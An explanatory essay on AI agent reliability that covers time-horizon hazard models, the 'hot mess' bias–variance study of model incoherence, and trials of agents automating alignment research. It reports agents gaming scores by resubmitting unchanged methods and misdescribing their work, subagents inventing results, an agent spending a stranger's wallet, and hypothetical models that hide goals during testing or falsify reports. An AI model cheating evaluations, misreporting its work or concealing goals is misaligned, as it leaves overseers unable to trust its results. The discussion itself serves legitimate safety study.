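Suppose half the tasks in a suite are familiar to an agent and half are unfamiliar. The agent has a constant hazard within each task, with a half-life of 16 hours on familiar tasks and one hour on unfamiliar ones. It completes 88% of familiar three-hour tasks and 12.5% of unfamiliar ones, so its 50% horizon is about three hours. If the hazard were the same for every task, that 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of 58 minutes. The actual 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, because the agent already fails more than a third of unfamiliar tasks of that length. A wider spread of difficulty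 widens the gap between the two horizons, because the agent fails more of the short tasks that are hard for it and still completes many of the long tasks that are easy for it.

METR reports a spread of this kind for a GPT-5 agent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. By the Princeton formula, the tasks it always solved or never solved would alone give it a consistency of at least 0.67. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's runs at a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% expected if the runs were independent.

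Ordinary work provides similar evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, working without human help, succeeded at 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. They completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the agents were equally likely to fail at any point in a task, doubling its length would have cut the success rate from 46% to about 21%. The smaller drop would be expected if some of the longer tasks suit the agents well.

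An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours may be nearly certain to succeed at a particular two-hour task, or nearly certain to fail. An operator therefore can't assume the odds are even, and has to test the agent on that kind of task to find out.

Estimates for higher success rates are much less certain. Many jobs need 99% success, but nobody has measured horizons at that level well. For Opus 4.5, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a curve of the shape METR uses, drawn through both of the model's horizons, implies about seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolations. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

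### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

In February 2026, Ord gave up the idea of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A re-analysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve with a parameter k, where the hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. The best fit for k was about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail later, and that the hazard falls even more for people.

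If the hazard does fall during a task, that would be good news for long jobs, but the curve alone doesn't establish that it does. In the example of familiar and unfamiliar tasks, the hazard is constant within each task. It appears to fall because the agent has failed most of the unfamiliar tasks by the later hours, so the tasks still running are mostly familiar ones. Ord warned of this effect in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that, for a curve of METR's shape, a mixture of constant hazards can explain the whole result whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and o3 all meet this condition.

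Repeated runs help separate the explanations. If the hazard is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is exactly as hard as completing a two-hour task of the same kind once. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, the two-hour task should be easier, because the agent faces the risky early stage only once. If the hazard rises, the two-hour task should be harder.

Zhao made this comparison on METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five most capable models on the older suite, the hazard appeared to rise. On the newer suite, this finding disappeared when the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on. The older result may have arisen because errors build on one another as an agent works, or because long tasks are harder for agents than the human times suggest.

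Zhao assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer, but this cannot be confirmed from the data. To test it, researchers would need to run agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation.

### The case for optimism

One objection to the arithmetic of compounding errors is that agents can notice and repair their mistakes. An agent writing software can run its code, read the error message and try again. If it makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and its chance of completing a 100-step job rises from 37% without repairs to 90%.

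The Princeton results give this some support, since most models kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed. But a failed tool usually produces an error message, while an agent that mistakes a live database for an old copy gets no warning. Agents are probably much better at correcting visible errors than wrong assumptions.

People may still be better than AI systems at correcting their mistakes during long tasks. In METR's early data, people had about a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half. If their risk of failure had stayed constant throughout a task, their success rate would have been roughly 6% at 12 hours, but it was above 20%. Ord thought they might be correcting earlier mistakes, though he noted that mixing people of different abilities would also make the success rate fall more slowly.

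The other reason for optimism is how fast the horizons have grown. In METR's original data, the 80% horizon was always shorter than the 50% horizon, but it doubled about as quickly, every 213 days compared with every 212. More capable models therefore became more reliable at tasks of any given length.

Growth has since sped up. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate of the 50% horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was much too conservative. She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.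 METR also has to rescore runs in which an agent cheated.

Two re-analyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling times changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. 80% horizons in that range, such as the 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, are also hard to estimate precisely, because success rates change so little with task length.

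Faster growth in horizons would also shorten the wait for dependable agents. With horizons doubling every seven months, Ord estimated that agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after they reached 50%. If horizons double every four months, the same calculation gives about two years. Both estimates assume a constant hazard rate, and the wait would be longer if the true 99% horizons are shorter than that assumption implies.

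### Benchmarks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are clearer than most jobs because they come with full instructions and a program can check the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark with figures AI companies have released about their own work. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks inside the companies at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

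These numbers are not directly comparable. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the work could be up to ten times faster. But he calculates gaps of 33 and 41 times between the company figures and the horizons he would expect from the models' general capability scores. Even a tenfold difference in human speed would leave gaps of about three and four times.

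Reliability is improving in this messier work too. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's estimate of the unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This is rapid progress, but agents still fail at these tasks more than half the time, so someone needs to check their work.

METR later extended its measurements in an update it presented in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report by MIT Technology Review, describes a suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked the models to design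 new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

Training may partly explain the difference. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because people may not know for months whether the choice was right. An agent working on such a problem also gets little feedback to help it notice and fix mistakes.

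## Are the errors random or systematic?

Suppose the storage agent wrongly deletes three live databases in every hundred it handles. The damage is the same whether these errors are random or systematic, but the remedy is different. If they are random, and the company restored everything and ran the agent again, it would lose three different databases. If they are systematic, the agent might be deleting every database that nobody has written to for a month, which is three in every hundred.

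If the mistaken deletions vary randomly from run to run, the company can run the agent several times and delete only the databases that every run selects. This doesn't help with a consistent fault, because every run will select the same wrong databases. But a consistent fault is easier to find in testing because it recurs whenever the conditions do, while a random one can go unnoticed through dozens of successful trials.

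The distinction also matters for more powerful systems. Random errors would resemble industrial accidents, but systematic ones could mean that a system was pursuing a goal nobody intended, which it would do more effectively as it became more capable.

### The hot mess theory

People who argue that a superintelligent AI would seize control usually assume it would pursue one goal consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher then at Google, doubted this because humans, the most intelligent creatures we know of, constantly contradict and sabotage themselves. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory.

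To test it, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them together listed 60 entities: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five then ranked all 60 by intelligence and six by coherence, with one person doing two of the three jobs. Nobody ranked both, and he did not tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

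Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and noted that the raters agreed about intelligence but differed wildly about coherence. Commenters discussing *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* on the forum LessWrong suspected that the raters had judged simplicity rather than coherence. One pointed out that an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water won't pull the lever when the tree is dry, yet it seems coherent because its behaviour is easier to describe than a rat's.

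Another commenter argued that incoherence offers little protection against a much stronger agent. People kill millions of amoebas when they pour bleach down a drain, however coherent the amoebas are. Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for something like this, suggesting that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If the total grows tenfold while the fraction halves, the agent is still five times as effective.

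### Bias and variance

In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restated his theory in terms of two standard statistical quantities, bias and variance. Three years later he was one of the researchers who measured them in language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a project from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, gave models the same tasks many times and split their errors into two parts:

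error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between individual answers and the model's own average. Error-incoherence is 0 when the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 when its mistakes cancel out on average.

For example, suppose a server has 100 gigabytes of free space and three agents estimate the figure repeatedly.

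| The agent's estimates | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 or 120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

The first two agents have the same total error. Averaging many estimates would give the right answer for the second agent but leave the first one wrong by 10 gigabytes.

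### What the experiments found

The team tested models current in the summer of 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models in several sizes. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. They also worked as agents to fix bugs in real software projects from SWE-bench, where automated tests check each fix. Finally, they answered questions about how they would behave in situations that matter for safety, such as being shut down.

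Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 attempts were split evenly across ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance came from changes in the prompt. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt. The team chose that example because it was among the most variable.

Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for every task and model they measured, and they describe it as their most robust finding.

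The effect of model size on coherence depended on how hard the questions were. The team grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model in the comparison reasoned about them, a rough guide to difficulty, and then compared models of different sizes. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell quickly on easy questions and slowly on hard ones. Larger models' errors were therefore more coherent on the easiest questions and less coherent on the hardest.

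The evidence for the second half of that result is disputed. In a LessWrong critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) argues that the upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise, and that in most of the experiments coherence either stayed the same or improved with size. For Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. One of the researchers replied that two of their three comparisons showed a robust link between greater intelligence and greater incoherence. However, those two were the 2023 survey, which the paper reuses, and an experiment with very small models trained for a single mathematical task. The third comparison, the only one that involved ordinary language models, had mixed results.

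In the mathematical experiment, the team trained models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The function was a simple bowl shape in four dimensions:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

Here b is the lowest point and the matrix A sets how steep the bowl is in each direction. The models had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, and each learned to predict the optimiser's next step from its current position. The team then let each model take 2,048 steps on its own from thousands of starting points. As model size increased, the models finished closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues took this to mean that a model learns the right objective sooner than it learns to pursue it reliably.

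RobertM objects that the smaller models' bias came from a lack of ability. A small model that stalls halfway down the bowl isn't aiming for a different point, so its bias is a poor proxy for a wrong goal. This seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the experiment about whether capable systems will pursue goals of their own.

The team also found that averaging several answers to the same question reduces incoherence. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If a model's squared bias is 0.1 and its variance is 0.3, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and the total error from 0.4 to 0.13. Error-incoherence falls from 0.75 to about 0.23.

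Agents can't always average over repeated attempts, because the first attempt may already do the damage, as when an agent deletes a database. A company could still ask ten copies of the agent whether to delete the database before any of them acts.

### A better model can look less coherent

Error-incoherence measures the mix of errors, which is easy to confuse with how erratic a model is. The difference shows up in the simplest case, a task that a model either passes or fails. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the share of runs that pass. The right result is 1 and the model's average result is p, so:

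bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

On a single task of this kind, error-incoherence equals the success rate. If a model's success rate improves from 20% to 90%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.9, even though it fails one-eighth as often. A model that passes half the time is as unpredictable as possible, but its error-incoherence is only 0.5.

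If we pick one failure at random from all the runs on a set of pass-or-fail tasks, error-incoherence is the chance that the model would pass the same task on another try.

Error-incoherence can rise or fall as models improve. Suppose a small model always solves 20 of 100 hard questions and never solves the rest. Its error-incoherence is 0. A larger model always solves the same 20 and solves another 40 half the time. It is more useful, but its error-incoherence is higher, at 0.17. The reverse can happen on easy questions. A small model that solves each question 80% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.8, while a larger model that always solves 95 of 100 and never solves the other five has an error-incoherence of 0.

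The same pattern appears in the Qwen3 comparison, where larger models became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on hard ones. The match doesn't prove that the arithmetic explains the result, because MMLU questions have more than two possible answers and the paper's main measure for multiple-choice questions uses logarithms instead of squares, so error-incoherence no longer equals p exactly. But a rise in error-incoherence on hard questions could simply mean that larger models had begun to solve some of them occasionally.

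The formula fits only the SWE-bench experiment exactly, because the team applied squared error to each automated test. But the arithmetic can't easily explain the experiment's main finding. Agents did worse on tasks that took more actions, and a lower success rate would by itself reduce error-incoherence, yet error-incoherence rose. Failures on the longer tasks must have come more often from tests that the agent sometimes passed.

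Three other results don't depend on the arithmetic. The optimiser experiment measured distances from a target, and the survey measured opinions. The team also asked the safety questions without multiple-choice options and measured how much the meaning of the replies varied. This measure didn't require a right answer or division by total error, and the replies still generally varied more when the models reasoned for longer.

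The models in the study are now several generations old, and researchers still need to run the same tests on newer ones. The Princeton study allows an indirect comparison, because its consistency score for a task, (2p − 1)², equals 1 minus four times the variance. Accuracy in that study rose much more than consistency, so variance probably made up a growing share of the remaining error, as we would expect from the arithmetic when models improve. Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis of METR's tasks suggests that failures are more systematic, because a system's runs at a task usually all ended the same way.

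### Does long reasoning scatter the answers?

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain why long reasoning and incoherent errors go together. The team tried to rule this out by dividing each model's attempts at each GPQA question into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was nearly the same in both, but the errors in the longer half were much more incoherent. The team found a similar result on SWE-bench when they divided attempts by number of actions.

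The comparison controls for differences in difficulty between questions and, because accuracy barely changed, for most of the effect of the success rate. Something else must have differed between the two halves. On multiple-choice questions, it may have been how widely the wrong answers were spread. Suppose a model gets a four-option question right 40% of the time. Using squared error, its error-incoherence is 0.4 if its wrong answers are always the same option, and 0.6 if they are split equally among the three wrong options.

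Another critic on LessWrong proposed an explanation along these lines. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two options, while a long argument can support almost any of them. Long attempts would then produce more varied mistakes because of the questions themselves, whatever model was answering. The within-question comparison can't rule this out, because it holds the question fixed but not the kinds of argument that fit into a short or long attempt.

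In another of the paper's experiments, the team varied the reasoning budget, which sets how much a model thinks before it answers. On GPQA, raising the budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning by itself made answers less coherent, a larger budget should have increased error-incoherence.

The more likely explanation is that uncertainty makes a model both reason for longer than usual and give less consistent answers. An operator can use the link between long reasoning and inconsistent answers without knowing its cause. If an agent takes far more steps than it normally needs for a job, it is worth running the job again or having a person check the result. Limiting the number of steps would probably help less, since the agent would be just as unsure.

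### Several faults under one name

Hägele and colleagues suggest, though they did not investigate it, that errors scatter because small deviations accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. They also argue that a language model is not naturally an optimiser, and that very few of the possible systems of its kind would pursue a fixed goal consistently. RobertM quotes a reply he had Claude write, which says that very few possible systems produce grammatical English either, yet language models do because developers train them to. One of the researchers accepted the comparison and said it supported their point, since every useful property takes work to train. But AI companies are doing that work when they train agents to finish long tasks, so the argument gives little reason to expect incoherence to last.

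A third critic thinks that error-incoherence combines at least three different faults. The storage agent could show any of them:

- It read at the start of the job that a database was live, but after hundreds of steps that fact no longer affected its decisions.
- It could have found out with a single query that the database was live, but it never looked.
- It took full account of the fact that the database was live, and deleted it anyway.

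To tell the causes of failure apart, the critic proposes taking a failed run and repeating the important fact just before the decision. If the agent now behaves well, it had lost track of the fact. If it still fails, researchers would give it an explicit chance to ask for more information. Only failures that persist after both changes would suggest a problem with what the agent values. The critic predicts that losing track of facts will be the most common fault in long runs, but reports no results.

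These faults can also produce either bias or variance. An agent that never checks whether a database is live will make the same mistake on every run, which counts as bias even though the agent has no wrong goal. An agent that loses track of a fact may do so at a different point each time, which counts as variance. High bias is therefore weak evidence of a wrong goal, and an investigator would need tests like the critic's to find the cause.

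### A small bias can still be dangerous

In their summary of the study, Hägele and colleagues write that future AI failures "may look more like industrial accidents" than like the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

RobertM responds with the example of a model that has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, but he sees no reason to rule out that it would pursue harmful goals coherently. A model with a thousand times as much of both would have the same ratio of variance to bias. One of the researchers replied that low bias is still much better, because any unintended goal would then vary between copies of the model and from moment to moment.

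That reply holds only for the situations researchers have tested. Bias on a benchmark is an average over its tasks, so a model that behaved perfectly on 999 kinds of task and always sabotaged the thousandth would have a low average bias. A model that concealed a wrong goal during testing would show no sign of that goal. RobertM complains that the paper assumes such models don't exist. The same researcher disagreed, arguing that a deceptive model would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted, which would count as bias. That is true, but the bias would appear only once the model had acted on its goal, after the tests had failed to give any warning.

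Comparing runs also doesn't measure how coherent each run is. A system can go wrong unpredictably and still pursue a single goal when it does. The agent that spent tokens from a stranger's wallet worked towards one end throughout. If it had done this in one run out of 20, the formula would have counted most of the error as variance. OpenAI's agents likewise pursued a goal over many steps in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

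One of the authors conceded part of this in a reply to RobertM. The author said that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more exact name for what they measured. They had not studied whether the errors within a single run fit together. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence", but the abstract on the website of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, still uses "incoherence" by itself. In their revised online summary, the team narrowed the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to the claim that scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent.

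The paper divides bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what its developers wanted. The study barely tests the second gap, which the authors believe was negligible because the benchmarks had clear right answers. They expect the first gap and the variance to shrink as models become more capable, and worry that the second gap would then account for most of the remaining error.

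Everyday work often has a gap of the second kind. If training rewarded the storage agent for reports that show more free space, the agent may alter its report on every run, and a more capable version would do so more convincingly. Comparing reports from ten copies would only confirm the false figure. Hägele and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

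## Can these systems be trusted to do safety research?

If a storage agent falsifies its reports, somebody has to find the cause and correct it through training. AI companies hope that other AI systems will do much of this work. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic noted that leading models already help to build their successors, and asked whether those models could also help with alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend.

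A plausible but wrong result could end up in the safeguards of a stronger system. Suppose an automated researcher reports that a new training method stops storage agents from altering their reports, but the retrained agent still alters them in a way that the researcher's test doesn't detect. A company that believes the result will train its next, more capable agent the same way, and may drop the human checks that would have exposed the fault.

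Companies have a strong reason to take this risk. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if AI speeds up work on more capable systems while safety still depends on a few slow human researchers, those researchers will probably run out of time. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also describe people as the bottleneck, because the field has far more promising ideas than researchers to test them.

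### Research that convinces but is wrong

Carlsmith's worry applies even to AI systems that don't want to deceive anyone. Such a system may still produce work that plays to its reviewers' biases, or cheat on their tests. Reviewers may also be unable to judge the work. They can usually assume that a human colleague was trying to get the right answer, so they mainly need to catch honest mistakes. They have less reason to assume this about a model whose training rewarded it for pleasing reviewers.

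Mistakes also do more harm in safety research. A company can restart a training run that a faulty result has ruined, but Carlsmith warns that it may not get a second try if the same kind of fault gets into a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) gives four reasons why reviewers may miss more errors in AI research than in human research. Training agents to satisfy reviewers removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The remaining mistakes may not resemble human ones, so experience of checking people's work helps less. Some arguments may be too hard for people to evaluate. And agents built from the same model and data may share more of their errors than human teams do. The paper adds that combining correct results badly can still produce an overconfident assessment. For example, ten sound tests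 of a storage agent are weak evidence of its safety if they all leave out the same dangerous situation.

How easily reviewers can catch a mistake depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith thinks checking is easiest when a number measures success, such as how often a model flatters its users. In ordinary science, people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can settle many disagreements with further experiments or mathematics. Checking is hardest in what he calls conceptual research, such as working out which dangers a safety plan must cover, because people can only reason and argue about the answer. Two studies from August 2026 tested agents on research that is easy to score and research that is not.

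### An open question, judged by experts

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. The agents could not look up the answers. The human researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

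The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, and was given $3,000 of model use, paid computing time and full access to the web. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines. People intervened technically only to fix a bug in the harness. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

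The papers were still poor. On a scale of 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the data paper scored 1, both clear rejections. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The data agent tried and dropped six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt will fail. A reader who knew less about the subject could easily have mistaken the conclusion for a careful negative result.

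A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and a conference review form, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither agent started again with a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell how good the AI reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection and it may reject every paper.

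Kirgis and colleagues found no sign, though, that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make the papers more convincing. Subagents, which did parts of the work, invented or misreported results five times, but the lead agent caught the problem each time because it was instructed to double-check their results.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers, and had co-written the study. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The team acknowledges these biases and has released the reviews so that others can judge. When the team repeated the data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness, they saw similar failures, although Sol did find a dataset with real changes, while Opus had mostly used artificial changes. The study covered only two questions, and the team plans to test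 more, along with newer models.

### Ten problems with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, also used Opus 4.8 agents, but to look for training methods to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

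A separate program scored every retrained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark it calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The program combined the benchmark results using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 53%. The program also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

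The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for flattery, and 96%, for reward hacking. They closed about 40% for invented claims and hidden uncertainty. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then ran Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The retrained models did better on almost every fault.

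For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is indirect, and suggest that agents could search for methods at scale while people choose the benchmarks and refine the most promising results.

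Some agents deliberately exploited the noise. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated the format of a benchmark or misdescribed what they were doing. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts, and none of the methods they reported came from them. However, Opus 4.8 also approved the agents' code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so the agents and their inspectors may have had the same blind spots.

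In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The setup is close to what developers hope to do with future systems, but the result is weaker evidence than the main experiment because the Petri audits used to guide the search were also used to calculate the final score.

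### Why one model did so well and so badly

Opus 4.8 did the research in both main experiments, so differences between models can't explain the results. The tasks and the grading were very different.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who graded the work | Researchers who had already studied the question | A program that tested the retrained model |
| What the grader could see | The paper, the fact that an AI wrote it, and their own unpublished findings | The model's results on every benchmark, including the hidden one |
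| What the grader could not see | An agreed right answer | Any behaviour the benchmarks left out |
| What the agents could not see | The researchers' paper | The test questions and the hidden benchmark |
| Feedback during the work | Written reviews from AI tools | A score for each method |

Chen's agents could try something, see the score and keep whatever worked. An agent with poor judgement can make progress this way, because it can drop ideas that score badly. Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves whether an idea had failed or they had tested it badly, and they were poor at this.

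The standards differed too. Of the agents' methods for reducing flattery, 98% followed an approach that other researchers had already published. That doesn't matter to a company that wants a less flattering model, but a conference reviewer would probably have marked the work down as unoriginal. Some safety work needs only a known method applied well, so the rejections may make agents look less useful than they are. But Chen's agents never had to decide what counts as deception or whether the benchmarks measured it, because people had already decided both.

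### How many accepted findings are true?

When no program can score the work, a company has to rely on reviewers. Even if the reviewers are good, a large share of the findings they accept can be false when most of the findings they receive are false. Suppose agents report 100 findings, of which 20 are true, and reviewers accept 95% of the true findings and 20% of the false ones. They accept 19 true findings and 16 false ones, so 46% of the accepted findings are false.

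In general, let b be the share of claimed findings that are true, t the share of true findings that reviewers pass, and f the share of false findings that they pass. Then:

share of accepted findings that are wrong = (1 − b)f / (bt + (1 − b)f)

| Change to the example | True findings accepted | False findings accepted | Share of accepted findings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 16 | 46% |
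| Reviewers pass every true finding | 20 | 16 | 44% |
| Reviewers pass only 5% of false findings | 19 | 4 | 17% |
| Half of the claimed findings are true | 47.5 | 10 | 17% |
| Both of the last two changes | 47.5 | 2.5 | 5% |
| Reviewers pass 60% of false findings | 19 | 48 | 72% |

Reviewers who catch more errors help a great deal, as do agents that make fewer false claims. Recognising more of the good work barely helps, because reviewers already pass nearly all of it. The last row represents Bowkis and colleagues' first concern. If developers keep training agents to get past the same reviewers, the reviewers will pass more false findings even though their skill hasn't changed.

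Adding a second reviewer with the same pass rates would cut the share of wrong findings from 46% to 15% if its mistakes were independent of the first's. The share would stay at 46% if the second reviewer made exactly the same mistakes, as another copy of the same model might.

Nobody knows how reliably experts judge AI safety research, but expert review is often inconsistent. NeurIPS ran an experiment in 2014 and again in 2021, each time having two committees review the same set of papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and that repeating the review would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers.

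### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes take over the most error-prone part of the review. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Unless the checker has a bug, a false proof cannot pass, however convincing it looks. This makes f in the formula above close to zero, so nearly every accepted proof is valid even if the model produces far more bad proofs than good ones.

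On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, which a computer can check. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

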